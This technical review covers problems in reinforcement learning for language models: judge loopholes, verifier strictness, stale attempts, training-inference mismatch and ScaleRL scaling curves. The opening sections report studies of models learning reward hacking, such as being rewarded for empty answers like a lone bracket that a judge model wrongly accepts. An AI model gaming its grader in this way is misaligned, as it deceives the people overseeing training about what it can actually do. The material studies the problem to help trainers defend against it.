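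Wider exploration carries a similar risk, because a model that tries more things also tries more ways to fool its judge. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, worked out which of these a model exploits first. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with GRPO and used a judge model as the only source of reward. Some judges accepted empty answers, such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:". For each such pattern, the researchers calculated

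exposure = responses per step × how often the model writes the pattern × how often the judge accepts it

and measured both rates before reinforcement learning began. The model learned an exploit in 12 of the 36 main runs, and the first one was always the pattern with the highest exposure. The pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only six.

No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 spread in these runs. If a judge accepts a pattern 60% of the time and the model writes it once in 10,000 responses, the exposure at 256 responses per step is 0.015. An exploration method that made the pattern a hundred times as common would raise the exposure to 1.5, close to that threshold.

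All the exploitation happened on hard problems, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On these, an accepted exploit is often the only rewarded attempt in its group, so it gets about 2.6 times the advantage it would get on an easy problem. Trainers searching for first successes also work on hard problems, so the first success they find may be an exploit.

The experiment did not test an exploration method directly. The patterns appeared naturally in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so the researchers planted them through fine-tuning. Exploitation was more common for patterns they had planted more often, but the trend fell just short of statistical significance. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) lists as an open question how to encourage exploration while limiting reward hacking when no program can check the answers.

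A stricter check removes exploits but makes first successes rarer. Suppose 2% of attempts are correct, and a loose test also accepts another 3% that are wrong. Then 34% of groups of eight attempts contain at least one reward, but most of the rewards go to wrong answers. A stricter test that rejects all the wrong answers and a quarter of the correct ones leaves a reward in only 11% of groups. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) found that, among existing checkers for mathematical answers, a stricter one stopped accepting partial answers but also accepted a narrower range of answers overall. Rarer first successes may explain why the search agents of Jayadas and colleagues learned less from exact-match rewards than from partial credit.

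A trainer can limit this loss by tightening the check only where it accepts wrong answers. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes a low-compute way to find these places before training, by sampling programs from the base model and looking for ones that pass the usual tests but fail a larger set. Such errors recur on every attempt at the same task, so a model can learn to exploit them. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) presents errors as less of a problem, but its controlled experiments flipped test results at random and did not include errors that recur in this way.

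### Attempts from an outdated policy

The removal tests assume that the software computes the update the theory describes. It often doesn't, which is one reason Lambert considers frontier reinforcement learning mostly an engineering problem. Lambert's textbook also calls data the largest factor in success. Zhang, by contrast, calls credit assignment the "core bottleneck".

Large systems generate text while they update the policy, as Beam's did, to avoid waiting for slow attempts. As a result, they train on attempts by an older policy. An attempt may start under version 100 of the policy and finish when the trainer has reached version 108. Some systems also load new weights during an attempt, so one attempt contains text from several versions.

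The resulting error grows as the policy moves further from the version that generated the attempt. How far it moves depends on the number of updates and the learning rate, which sets the size of each update.

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters and sent new weights to the generating software once every S updates. The largest stable learning rate was roughly proportional to 1/S. For example, if a rate of 0.000002 is just stable when S is 8, the limit when S is 32 is about 0.0000005. In runs that collapsed, halving the learning rate roughly doubled the number of updates before the collapse, so a run can still collapse after a long period of rising reward.

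Old attempts can also do harm without causing a collapse. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) found that early learning was slower when the trainer accepted older attempts. In *GAC* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model trained on fresh attempts scored 53.8%. When trained on attempts 16 updates old, it scored 4 to 5 points lower with existing correction methods and 53.7% with the paper's own correction. When the attempts were 32 updates old, GRPO without any correction collapsed.

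### Different probabilities from the same weights

Fresh attempts can still come from a slightly different policy than the one being trained. Most systems use one program to generate text and another to compute updates, because the two jobs benefit from different optimizations. Both programs load the same weights, but they may add numbers in a different order and therefore round differently. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) gives an example in a 4-bit number format, where (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 equals 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) equals 2.

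Training normally uses more precise formats, but small errors still add up from layer to layer. They matter most in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. A tiny difference can change which subnetworks a program selects, which changes everything computed afterward.

Suppose the training program gives a token a probability of 0.50, but the generating program produces it 52% of the time. If every attempt earns a reward of 1, there is nothing to learn. But the average update still raises the token's probability, in proportion to 0.52 − 0.50, because the token appears more often than the training program's probability implies. The generating program then receives the new weights and again produces the token slightly too often, so the error builds up. Marek and Ryabinin call this drift. They show that a group baseline reduces drift but doesn't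 remove it, because the expected advantage is still positive at some points in a response and negative at others.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports a test that removes this obstacle. The researchers wrote generation software that produces exactly the same probabilities as the training program, and compared it with standard software. Both runs trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on mathematics, with one update per batch of fresh attempts, so neither run used old data.

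| | Training reward | Score on AIME 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard software, around step 280 | 0.574 | 0.293 |
| Standard software, after the decline | 0.255 | 0.067 |
| Matching software | 0.753 | 0.534 |

The mismatch alone ruined the run. In another experiment, with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the update moved the probability of 17.3% of the tokens examined in the wrong direction. With matching software, this happened to none of the tokens.

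### How small ratios multiply

Software that makes the training and generating programs compute matching probabilities generates text more slowly, so most systems allow some mismatch and correct the update instead. They use importance sampling, which multiplies the update by the ratio of the probability the training program assigns to the text to the probability the generating program assigns to it. The same correction works for attempts generated by an old policy. According to the documentation of verl, an open-source training library, the exact weight for a whole attempt is the product of the ratios at all its steps.

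These products can become extreme. If every token in a 10,000-token response has a ratio of 1.001, the weight is 1.001^10,000, or about 22,000. If every ratio is 0.999, the weight is about 0.000045. The first response would dominate the batch, and the second would hardly count. Small differences have the largest effect when they are all in the same direction. If the ratios varied at random between 0.999 and 1.001, most of the differences would cancel, and the weight would usually stay within about 10% of 1.

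Trainers therefore usually apply the ratio to each token separately and cap it, which limits the noise but leaves some of the error uncorrected. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) calculated from measurements on a mixture-of-experts model that even using exact ratios for each token raised their bound on the error from noise more than twentyfold. They lowered the cap for tokens the model was confident about, because a large ratio there is a stronger sign of a fault. This gave the best average score on five mathematics benchmarks for all three models they tested.

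Marek and Ryabinin subtract the drift itself, which they estimate from the generating program's probabilities for its 128 most likely tokens. When they made the generating program less precise, subtraction worked at least as well as capped ratios, and it did better by a wider margin as the mismatch grew. For old attempts, combining subtraction with ratios worked better than ratios alone.

### What ScaleRL measured

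Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing design choices. They fitted a curve to each run:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the computation used so far, and R is the pass rate on 1,000 problems kept out of training. The pass rate starts at R₀ and approaches the final level A. It has made half of that gain when C reaches C_mid, and B sets how steeply it rises.

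Suppose R₀ is 0.2, A is 0.6, B is 1 and C_mid is 4,000 GPU-hours. The pass rate is then 0.40 after 4,000 GPU-hours, 0.52 after 16,000 and 0.58 after 100,000. Halving C_mid would produce the same gains with half the GPU-hours, but the pass rate would still never exceed 0.6.

The researchers combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and used it to train an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. These are some of the comparisons behind the recipe:

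| Choice | Effect on the final level | Effect on speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More precise arithmetic in the output layer | Rose from 0.52 to 0.61 | No clear gain |
| CISPO, a policy gradient with capped ratios, instead of *DAPO*'s clipping | Much higher | Faster |
| Responses of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Higher | Slower at first |
| Larger batches | Higher | Slower at first |
| Sending new weights to the generators after every update | About the same | Much faster |
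| 8 to 32 attempts per problem, with the total fixed | About the same | About the same |

Model size also mattered a great deal. A larger mixture-of-experts model outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the computation for reinforcement learning.

Precise arithmetic reduces the mismatch between the two programs, so the gain from it is good evidence for Lambert's view. A rounding error had looked like a limit on what the model could learn. Staleness was less of a problem in these runs, which worked best when the trainer could get up to eight updates ahead of the generators.

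But the effect of each choice varied with the setup. When Khatri and colleagues started from the full recipe and undid one choice at a time, most runs reached about the same final level and differed mainly in speed. Lower precision then made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, though it still hurt the larger one. Three repeated runs suggested a margin of error of 0.02 for the final level. The effect of dropping easy problems is also uncertain. Dropping them raised the fitted final level in one comparison, but Khatri and colleagues count such choices among those that mainly affect speed.

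The study also gives no basis for ranking the three old difficulties. It measured success with the same kind of check that supplied the reward, so it would not have detected a flaw in that check. It covered single responses to mathematics problems and some programming problems, and it left step rewards to future work.

### Newer evidence on scaling

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested whether early results show that a run will level off. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model for 200 steps and fitted both ScaleRL's curve and a straight line against the logarithm of computation. The two fits were often almost identical. They then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the total computation. A model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and code leveled off as the curve predicted.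 Forecasts were reliable for mathematics but less reliable for coding and planning.

The changes inside the model may be easier to predict. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2025) found that a rank-1 part of each weight change accounted for over 99% of the gain in reasoning and grew almost linearly during training. Extending this trend from early checkpoints sped up training by up to 2.5 times and kept more than 96% of the reasoning performance. But this method only predicts where a run is heading, and a run with a flawed reward could be just as predictable.

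### What would make a difficulty "core"

Zhang and Lambert may disagree less than it seems, because "core" can mean several things. If a core difficulty is one that anyone who trains a model by reward has to face, then credit assignment, exploration and reward design all qualify. Old attempts and mismatched probabilities don't, because a trainer who accepted slower training could avoid them by waiting for every attempt and using matching software.

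If a "core" difficulty is one that more computation can't remove, reward design fits best. With enough attempts, the noise in a single score averages out, and the model will find any solution it has some chance of producing, although the number of attempts needed may be far too large to run. But more training on a flawed reward can make the model worse.

Lambert's answer is convincing if we judge obstacles by the amount of work they involve. Lambert describes runs that use more than 10,000 chips for weeks and about a million training environments. But some of the data work, such as Reflection's selection of tasks for Beam, is also work on exploration and reward design.

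Finally, "core" can mean the obstacle whose removal would help most today, which differs from run to run. For the mixture-of-experts model that declined after step 280, it was the mismatch. For the billing agent, it was exploration at first and the reward later. Zhang's case for credit assignment is strongest for long agent tasks, but the measured gain from a critic on software tasks was small. A fair ranking would require testing each remedy separately on the same long agent task, with the same budget.
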